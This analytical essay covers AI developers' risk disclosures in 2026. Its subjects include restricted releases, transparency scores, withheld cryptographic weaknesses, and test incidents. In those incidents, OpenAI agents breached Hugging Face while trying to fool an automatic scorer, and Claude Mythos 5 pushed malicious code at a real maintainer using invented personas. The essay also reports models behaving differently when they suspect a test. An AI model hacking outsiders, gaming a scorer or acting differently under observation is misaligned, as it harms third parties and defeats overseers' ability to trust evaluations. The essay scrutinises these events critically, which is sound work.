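Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the open model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could also produce the demonstration. On this account the marginal risk was close to zero, much the same argument AISLE had made about Mythos. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government had given the public no evidence to challenge the company's account. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the technique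 in more than 99% of attempts but also interrupted more harmless programming work.

The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. The government had already let a group of American organisations resume using Mythos 5, while other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign, were still waiting.

On June 26, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners at the government's request, rather than under an order. OpenAI described the government's role mildly, saying it had shared information about the partners' participation with the government, but Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported that customers first needed government clearance. The Next Web (2026) called it the first launch of an advanced American model under a government-managed access list. OpenAI objected to making such a process permanent because it kept the best tools from defenders and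 other users.

When OpenAI prepared to release Sol more widely in July, a White House official denied having approved it and said that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This was legally true of Sol. But OpenAI received the request while Anthropic's best models were unavailable to much of the world, so it had good reason to think that refusing could hurt its business. The government had also never published the standard that Anthropic had allegedly failed, so other developers could not tell how to avoid the same treatment.

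### OpenAI's broad release of Astra

OpenAI faced a similar choice in August over its next model, Astra. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached this conclusion only the night before. OpenAI thus warned people early about a possible danger without giving attackers anything they could use.

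By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the critical level. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws and devise attacks on many well-protected systems without a person directing each step. During one test it found and used two unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.

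OpenAI released the model to the public two days later, as its *Safety overview* (2026) describes, but limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers. A wider group of defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This resembled Anthropic's arrangement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and was much less restrictive than Anthropic's treatment of Mythos Preview in April.

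| Model | First release in 2026 | Who could use it first | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7 | About 50 organisations | None |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | Everyone | Immediate, but suspended from June 12 to July 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26 | Partners known to the US government | July 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Everyone, without the strongest hacking abilities | Immediate |

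A broad release gives ordinary users most of a model's benefits, but it depends much more on safeguards than a restricted one does. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra's training thus failed to stop about one attempt in 12. OpenAI had other defences, including classifiers and account checks, so most of these attempts might still have failed. A restricted release like that of Mythos Preview prevents the public from making such attempts.

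OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the testers included the US government and critical infrastructure companies, but declined to name the organisations. Anthropic had named its launch partners, so people could see which large companies had gained an advantage. Fortune also reported that OpenAI saw defensive security sales as a critical source of revenue. Reserving Astra's best abilities for approved defenders could reduce misuse and also make OpenAI's security programme more attractive to paying customers.

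OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of cybersecurity defenders. That same week, Anthropic loosened the safeguards on its updated Fable and Mythos models after customers complained about refusals. It promised 85% fewer interruptions for questions about medicine or biology, and about 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions for some users, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. Fewer false alarms would let more doctors and programmers use the models' full abilities. Those percentages don't measure whether the new safeguards miss dangerous requests more often.

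## What developers disclose about the dangers of their own models

Customers have to rely on Anthropic to measure whether its looser safeguards let more dangerous requests through, and to publish the results. Developers usually have stronger commercial reasons than safety reasons to withhold risk information such as these results and incident reports.

### Why silence should count as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why sellers may find it hard to hide bad news. Suppose five developers have tested their models for safety and scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 out of 100. Each can publish its score or say nothing, but cannot lie. Customers know that all five ran the test, and assume that each silent developer has the average score of all the silent ones.

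Suppose five developers have scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. If none of them publishes, customers assume each has the average of 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. The other three average 30, which gives the developer with 50 a reason to publish. The last two average 20, so the developer with 30 publishes as well. Customers can then work out that the remaining developer scored 10.

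This reasoning fails if customers don't know whether there is a result to publish. Suppose half of all developers never run the test. Their models would average 50 if tested, and these developers outnumber those hiding a 10 or a 30 by five to two. Customers who can't tell the two groups apart should assume that a silent developer's model would score about 41, so developers with a 10 or a 30 do better by staying silent. A developer that expects a bad result also does better by not testing.

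Publishing must also place little burden on developers, customers must be able to check what a developer publishes, and enough of them must notice and care when it publishes nothing. The AI market often lacks these conditions. About half of the large companies that Just Capital reviewed made none of the AI disclosures it looked for, which suggests that staying silent does them little harm.

If people expect a system card with every new model, they can notice when one is missing, as they did when Meta released Llama 4 without a safety assessment. Incidents don't follow a schedule, so the public doesn't know there is anything to disclose unless a victim or an employee speaks up. This makes a hidden incident what Pozen calls a deep secret.

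### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) is the latest edition of the most thorough measure of what AI companies disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which cover what went into a company's main model (such as data and computing power), the model's abilities and risks, and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), those two published nothing about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them.

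The fall in the average exaggerates how much companies changed. Four of the 13 companies were new to the index, and all four scored badly: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The other nine averaged 49, so the newcomers account for about half of the drop. The researchers also added indicators and made several old ones harder to satisfy, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

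Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven had lower scores in the second year and two (IBM and Writer) had higher ones. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, but the median change was a loss of five or six points. A loss of that size could be due to harder indicators rather than greater secrecy.

Companies also cooperated less. In 2024 they gave the researchers previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which explains much of that year's rise from 37 to 58. In 2025 only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, and the researchers had to compile Anthropic's themselves. Some companies also disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing how much computing power and energy it had used for training.

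Many of the indicators concern matters such as data licences and energy use, so a high score is not evidence that a model is safe. On risk, Wan and colleagues found that companies tended to publish test results but often described their methods too briefly for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, which matters because a model can do well on questions it was trained on.

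A system card can also report a problem without giving readers what they need to judge it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examined the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, the model privately treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But the card gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse in ordinary use, so readers needed that estimate to decide how far to trust the card's other results.

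### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI models attacked outsiders who had nothing to do with the two hacking tests the models were taking. OpenAI ran one test, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the other, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was the worst offender.

| | OpenAI models' breach of Hugging Face | Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | July 11 to 13 | July 25 to 28 |
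| Tester noticed | July 19 | July 28 |
| First public account | July 16, by Hugging Face | August 4, by AISI |
| Developer's first public statement | July 21 | August 4 |
| Developer's detailed account | August 26 | October 23 |

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible only after an internal alert on July 19. It told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21.

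OpenAI confessed quickly once it knew. But the victim had already gone public and involved the police, so others might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway. Its quick confession is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than a confession to something nobody else had noticed.

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models had carried out the attack, that one of them was unreleased, and that it had reduced their safeguards for the test. It said its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not mention that staff had seen earlier signs of trouble. Hugging Face published a 23-page account a week later. OpenAI's update at that time was seven bullet points long, as Emily Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. In the update, OpenAI disclosed that the models had also got into four accounts on other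 services.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on August 26, contained more damaging admissions. In late May, about six weeks before the attack began, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. A security alert on June 27 led staff to further unauthorised activity, but they advised that the test need not stop. On July 5 they found that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on July 7, and the events that led to the breach began the next day. The company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

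Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report left out the instructions the company had given the agents. The report also left out the code and the examples of the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a conference. OpenAI may have had a good reason to omit the code, which could help an attacker. The instructions would probably help attackers much less, and outsiders need them to judge whether the researchers had encouraged the behaviour.

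OpenAI also invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and published 91 pages of findings. The reviewers corrected OpenAI's first explanation that the models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. They found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

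However, OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of July 7 to 13, after the warnings in May, June and early July. The public has only OpenAI's account of who knew what during the weeks when staff might have prevented the breach.

### What AISI and Anthropic said about Mythos 5

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of its 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. AISI published its account a week after discovering the incident.

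AISI disclosed its own mistakes. It had deliberately left internet access on and had not reconsidered that quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and errors in some instructions made the task look impossible to complete without breaking the rules. A tester that depends on its reputation for competence gains nothing obvious from admitting this. AISI and its partners left the names of the people and projects involved out of their public accounts, which protects those people, and readers lose little by it.

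Anthropic was less direct at first. It said the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to test AI agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). This was a reasonable comment on AISI's methods, but it didn't explain what was wrong with the model. Anthropic addressed that question on October 23 in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and AISI published its own investigation the same day.

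For that investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work to include as many as 16 indications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 still attacked in every run they observed, although when asked directly, it usually said that an attack would harm someone. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

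Anthropic and AISI both found that newer Claude models behaved better, but they raised different explanations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought better training might have helped, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models had recognised the test. If Anthropic alone had published, readers might have heard only the more flattering explanation.

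### First explanations that favoured the developer

Anthropic had already disclosed three other incidents on July 30. In each, a Claude model broke into real systems during a test that was supposed to have no internet access. The company found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It at first described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly said it was in a simulation.

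On September 9, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that explanation. After further experiments, it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards believing in a simulation despite considerable evidence against it. The company said it should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about Claude's beliefs. It published the full transcript of the most serious case so that others could check its analysis.

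Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Its own search had missed this one, which came to light in August only because staff were collecting transcripts for a review by METR. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Preparing for an outside review had therefore improved Anthropic's knowledge of its own models before the reviewers reported anything.

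OpenAI and Anthropic both gave early explanations that proved wrong, and Anthropic's made its model look better than the evidence justified. Fast disclosure makes such errors more likely, but waiting until October would have kept the public ignorant for months. A developer can avoid most of the problem by immediately publishing the dates and known effects and saying it does not yet know the cause.

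Some commentators suspected that the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful models, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. OpenAI's admission that its models could break into a well-known company does have some advertising value. The day after its technical report, OpenAI joined Anthropic and more than 100 other organisations in an open letter on defence against AI hacking. The letter urged AI companies to give the defenders of critical infrastructure access to AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve*. But a company trying to impress customers would be unlikely to tell them that its staff had seen a security alert and let the test continue.

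### Losing an outside tester

AISI depends on developers to let it test models before release. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model in September without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic had paused some outside hacking tests while it tightened its security. The pause was a defensible precaution because AISI's test had exposed real people to an attack.

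The decision also meant that buyers had no pre-release result from AISI. They had Anthropic's own finding that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI included Mythos 5.1 in its later investigation. But a developer could use the same freedom to avoid a tester that had embarrassed it, and outsiders would find it hard to know that this was the reason.

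OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it on September 3. In simulations, the model made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI published this on September 28, more than three weeks after the release. Testing before release helps a developer fix problems, but customers can use the results to choose a model only if they are published by launch day.

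### The resignations of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Employees can reveal what a company's reports omit. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk.

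Hubinger thus agreed with Coxon that the danger was serious, but that doesn't answer Coxon's other charge, about the companies' conduct. Someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility could believe either that Anthropic is behaving responsibly or that it isn't.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). Robinson was unusually well placed to know how the reports compared with what staff had found. But "broken" could mean anything from overwork to suppressed test results, and OpenAI's reply was equally general.

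The incident reports are more useful evidence because they contain dates and decisions that other people can check. OpenAI could give Robinson a response that can also be checked by letting an outsider compare its published safety reports with the drafts and the underlying test results.

### When a confidential audit can replace publication

Some risk information should stay confidential. The complete transcripts of AISI's test contain an attempted attack and private details about the people it targeted. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read them in full, while a larger group saw redacted versions. Järviniemi and colleagues say that METR will have access for an independent review. If METR can publish its conclusions freely, the public loses little by not seeing the transcripts.

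A confidential audit is a poor substitute for publishing information that would endanger nobody, such as the date of a missed alert or the share of harmful requests a model refuses.

An audit's value also depends on its terms. OpenAI chose a single week for METR and Redwood to examine. Anthropic's agreement gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides can agree to extend it. These terms are better because they let reviewers trace a problem to its cause. Auditors also need to be free to publish unfavourable findings and to say when a redaction hides something important. But METR works by invitation at both companies, and either could decline to invite it again.

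California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new model. Developers may remove passages to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify what they remove and keep the original for five years. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, includes a section on what the company redacts. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it.

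SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state agency within 15 days, but the agency does not have to publish the individual reports. The definition is narrow, mostly covering death, injury and catastrophic harm, along with models that deceive their developer in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue over whether the Hugging Face breach qualifies. The law does not require an outside audit, though developers must say to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

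The European Union's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with its AI Act, relies more on confidential reporting. Signatories with the most capable models send their full safety frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, and publish summaries where needed to assess or reduce risk. They must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models, with some exceptions. Unlike METR, the AI Office can demand more information and impose fines. Customers still have to trust that the office reads the reports carefully and acts on them.

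The White House has so far relied on voluntary commitments, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Companies can usually replace auditors they hire, so the auditors will need protection from dismissal over unwelcome findings. They may also have little to measure the companies against at first, since the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027.

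## The cryptographic weaknesses found in 2026

An outside auditor can check the honesty of a developer's incident report without publishing anything that would help an attacker. It is harder for outsiders to judge a developer that knows of a weakness in the cryptography protecting the internet, because almost any useful detail could also help someone exploit it. Anthropic faced three versions of this problem between July and December 2026. It published one set of findings in full, published another after showing it to outside experts, and withheld a third. OpenAI also found weaknesses and withheld them.

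### What cryptography protects

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep information private and to prove where it came from. When someone opens a bank's website, the browser uses a digital signature to check that the site belongs to the bank. The browser and the site then use a shared secret key to encrypt, or scramble, everything they send each other. Without these protections, criminals could read or alter people's email and bank transfers.

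Two computers that have never been in contact use public-key cryptography to agree on a key safely. It depends on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the answer. The RSA algorithm relies on this problem, and elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different one. Most public-key cryptography on today's web uses one of these two methods, and elliptic curves also protect the signatures that authorise bitcoin payments.

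Most security flaws are programming mistakes that a programmer can correct. A mathematical weakness is a shortcut through the hard problem an algorithm relies on, so it affects every program that uses the algorithm, however carefully written. A weakness is more serious the more work it saves an attacker. The times below are for a hypothetical machine that performs a billion billion steps a second.

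| Steps needed to break the algorithm | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | About 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | About 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | About 14 days |
| 2⁷⁰ | About 20 minutes |

Many cryptographers would call an algorithm broken if its designers expected an attack to take 2¹²⁸ steps and someone found one that took 2¹⁰⁰, even though nobody could carry out that attack. They would also call it broken if the attack took 2⁷⁰ steps, which would be a disaster.

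Quantum computers use quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary machines. A powerful enough one could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, but nobody has built one that powerful yet. Post-quantum cryptography is a family of algorithms designed to resist such computers, as the NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* explains. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the US government's civilian standards for cryptography, has adopted several of these algorithms. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The messaging app Signal and Cloudflare already use some post-quantum cryptography, and the NSA had a programme for moving secret government systems to it before the December findings were announced.

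### HAWK and AES, published in July

On July 28 Anthropic published two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview had developed. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as an additional post-quantum standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the model found the weakness in about 60 hours. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the attack cut the work needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. But HAWK's main attraction was that it was compact and fast, and it would now need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended.

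The other attack was on AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. The standard version scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack works only on a weakened version with seven. Cryptographers study such versions to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, but the attacker would still have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ (about 40 million trillion trillion) messages of the attacker's choosing.

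Outsiders could check the HAWK result quickly because Anthropic published code that carries out the attack on a weakened version. Nobody can run the AES attack, so cryptographers have to follow the argument on paper. The model devised the attack in a week, and two Anthropic researchers, who were not specialists, then took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. Anthropic published the model's reasoning along with the paper, which helps others look for mistakes, but checking the attack is still slow.

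Publishing the attacks did little harm, since no product used HAWK and nobody could come close to carrying out the AES attack. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June and informed NIST's public mailing list on the day it published. NIST invites this kind of attack so that weak proposals fail before anyone depends on them. Researchers had earlier broken another candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop. The most useful information for attackers was probably that each result cost about $100,000 in computing and that the person directing the HAWK work was not an expert in that kind of cryptography, but defenders needed to know this too.

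In the same post, Anthropic asked how researchers should react if a model found attacks with an immediate effect on real systems. It said that academics, governments and companies would all have to help answer the question.

### Rumours before the lattice papers

In November, people on social media began claiming that AI laboratories had secretly found ways to break common encryption. The rumours spread partly because AI had just solved several famous mathematical problems. On November 29, *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that several prominent cryptographers had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to assess discoveries that could break encryption and advise on how to disclose them. An Anthropic engineer shared the group's website, and some people took this as a hint that Anthropic had found something. He then had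 to explain that the group was independent and that he had not meant to announce anything.

One of the group's members, Vinod Vaikuntanathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that day that some of the rumours were exaggerated and others "flat out wrong", and urged people not to believe unverified claims. His advice was sound, but three days later the US government confirmed that AI companies had made discoveries they had not published, so people who had dismissed all the rumours were also mistaken.

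On November 30, Anthropic published its lattice papers, which describe a new attack on the kind of mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, cryptography that people already use. The attack requires a quantum computer far beyond anything that exists. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, explained in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that it does not improve on known attacks by ordinary computers against the main lattice systems. CIRG described the computing power needed as "galactic". Privacy International pointed out in *Mathematics, cryptography and AI*, published on December 1, that people already knew of quicker attacks, which were also impossible in practice.

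Anthropic had shown the result to CIRG first. Privacy International, a campaign group, preferred this to telling intelligence agencies in secret. Because the papers were public and independent experts had assessed them, a reader worried about the lattice result could find a reliable answer within about a day. Readers could find no such answer to the wider rumour, because nobody had published anything that experts could assess.

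### The December findings, day by day

Most of what the public knows about the withheld weaknesses comes from short official statements and journalists' unnamed sources. Accounts of the earliest events in this timeline come from *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) and a Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post published as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

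| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer | AI companies and the US government begin private talks about encryption |
| October | Anthropic pauses its AI cryptography research, according to one source |
| November | Google largely halts its own |
| November 30 | The Information reports that OpenAI has paused similar work |
| December 2 | The NSA and other agencies announce unspecified discoveries and urge faster migration |
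| December 3 | A British official confirms the discovery; NIST publishes a short statement |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI say that the discoveries were theirs |
| December 6 | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering controls on research |
| December 7 | The New York Times identifies elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern |
| December 8 | Anthropic restricts the use of Claude for breaking cryptography; the NSA defends its role |

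On December 2 the NSA told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had responsibly disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and called these, together with the existing worry about quantum computers, a "significant threat" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The same day, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said jointly that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

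Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two announcements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They are compatible if the danger is serious but some way off, but readers had to work this out. The NSA's wording also made it hard to tell how much of the threat came from the new discoveries and how much from quantum computers.

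Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the advice that night. On December 3 Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed the discovery, calling it "new" and "valid", though he too saw no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published their joint statement on Saturday, December 5. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. According to the companies, the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and said they would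 not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. VandeHei reported the next day that the AI companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Until that Saturday, many people had confused the two sets of findings. Anthropic's lattice papers described a theoretical attack on the new standards, and two days after they appeared, the government told everyone to adopt those standards quickly. Someone who had read only the headlines could have concluded that the replacement standards were the ones that had failed. NIST's statement of December 3 did little to help. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), NIST expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards after a review of research that Anthropic had reported, but it seemed to be referring to the published lattice work and did not address the secret findings.

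### Rumour as a cost of partial disclosure

The agencies alarmed people without giving them enough information to know what to replace first. Others tried to supply the missing information. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the announcements. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, guessed at the discovery from the algorithms that the NSA's guidance singled out. Bruce Schneier passed on a source's claim that one common algorithm was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from other people.

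None of this shows which algorithms are weak or how weak they are. A hospital IT manager who read all four could not have known whether to replace equipment that month or the following year. Some of the four may have had inside information and others may have been guessing, but readers could not tell which were which.

Valsorda applied the mosaic-making that Pozen described to the government's own advice. An agency that tells people which algorithms to replace most urgently also gives them clues about which ones are weak. Keeping the algorithm's name secret therefore probably hindered skilled attackers, who can make the same inference, less than it confused everyone else.

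Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher who first published his post on December 4, worries that panic will lead to a rushed migration. It would resemble the repairs made before 2000 to software that might misread the date, but without the years of planning and testing. A hurried change can disable an important system just as an attack can. Soghoian also notes that academic cryptographers, who would normally explain such a discovery to the public, were mostly silent. As he understands it, those who know the details have promised secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke.

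Investors also reacted to the announcement of December 2, which Reuters linked to a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin. The Rupture Brief reported that on December 5 the price rose about 3%, from roughly $43,300 to $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. The joint statement had not addressed whether bitcoin's mathematics was affected, so traders were betting on something a small number of people already knew. There is no evidence that any of those people traded on it, but the temptation to do so grows the longer such a secret is kept.

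### The case for withholding the details

Organisations have to find every place where they use the weak algorithm, replace it and make sure their systems can still communicate with everyone else's, because they cannot patch a mathematical problem as they would a software flaw. This is especially hard for machines with built-in computers, such as medical devices and factory equipment. Anthropic and OpenAI have more money and engineers than most organisations, and they expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. If they finish on the last day of June, they will have taken 207 days from the joint statement, more than twice Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline.

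Migration also cannot protect messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA warned on December 2 that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read once they have the means. If anyone published a practical method, those stored messages would be exposed however quickly people changed their systems. A forged signature, by contrast, is useful only while someone still accepts the old algorithm. The argument for keeping the method secret is therefore stronger if the weakness affects encryption than if it affects only signatures, and the public does not know which is the case.

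VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials also worried that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make its own progress. The companies have since restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

Others may find the same weaknesses without stealing the work. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, and they pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. If the gap is the same in cryptography, a downloadable model with the abilities that Anthropic's had in October would appear between February and May 2027, when the two companies may not have finished their own migration. The gap could be longer, because the institute compared released models and Anthropic's was unreleased.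 Even so, the estimate suggests that secrecy will give defenders months rather than years of extra time.

This makes the decision to warn people easier to defend than complete silence. A warning tells rivals that there is something to find, but if they are likely to find it anyway, giving defenders time matters more than withholding that hint. According to VandeHei, the NSA warned the public sooner than even the companies had expected, and all three companies welcomed its guidance.

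The secrecy about dates is harder to justify. An attacker gains little from learning whether Anthropic made its discovery in June or September. But without the dates, outsiders cannot check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses promptly, or find out how long the government waited before warning anyone. In the Hugging Face case, the dates in OpenAI's later report revealed the missed warnings.

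### Slower disclosure or slower research

In her December 4 article, Goldwasser supports careful disclosure when a discovery could threaten systems in use, particularly if defenders need time to assess it and respond, but she opposes slowing down the research itself. She argues that people trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, and that foreign adversaries would keep trying even if Americans stopped. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in cryptography, but other cryptographers have long accepted this reasoning.

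Anthropic and OpenAI cited her article approvingly in their joint statement and defended testing their models' ability to break cryptography. Reuters' sources say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused some of this research at the NSA's request. VandeHei confirms the request but says it was unclear whether every company complied. If the sources are right, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed an argument for continuing research but left out that the government had persuaded them to pause some of their own, even though the omission did not protect any algorithm.

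The NSA is considering going further. On December 6 Reuters reported three proposals that the agency had already shared with AI companies. Under these, people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would get a first look at any significant finding, and commercial users would face limits on using AI to look for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether the government meant to make these rules compulsory, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

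Security clearances are common for private employees who do secret work for the government, but the government has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. In *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, Constantin (2026) says the idea could be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the 1990s. Clearances generally go only to US citizens, so the rule could exclude many foreign researchers at AI companies.

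In a podcast broadcast the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees what and when. But Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reported on December 7 that large companies and independent experts thought research controls would harm national security.

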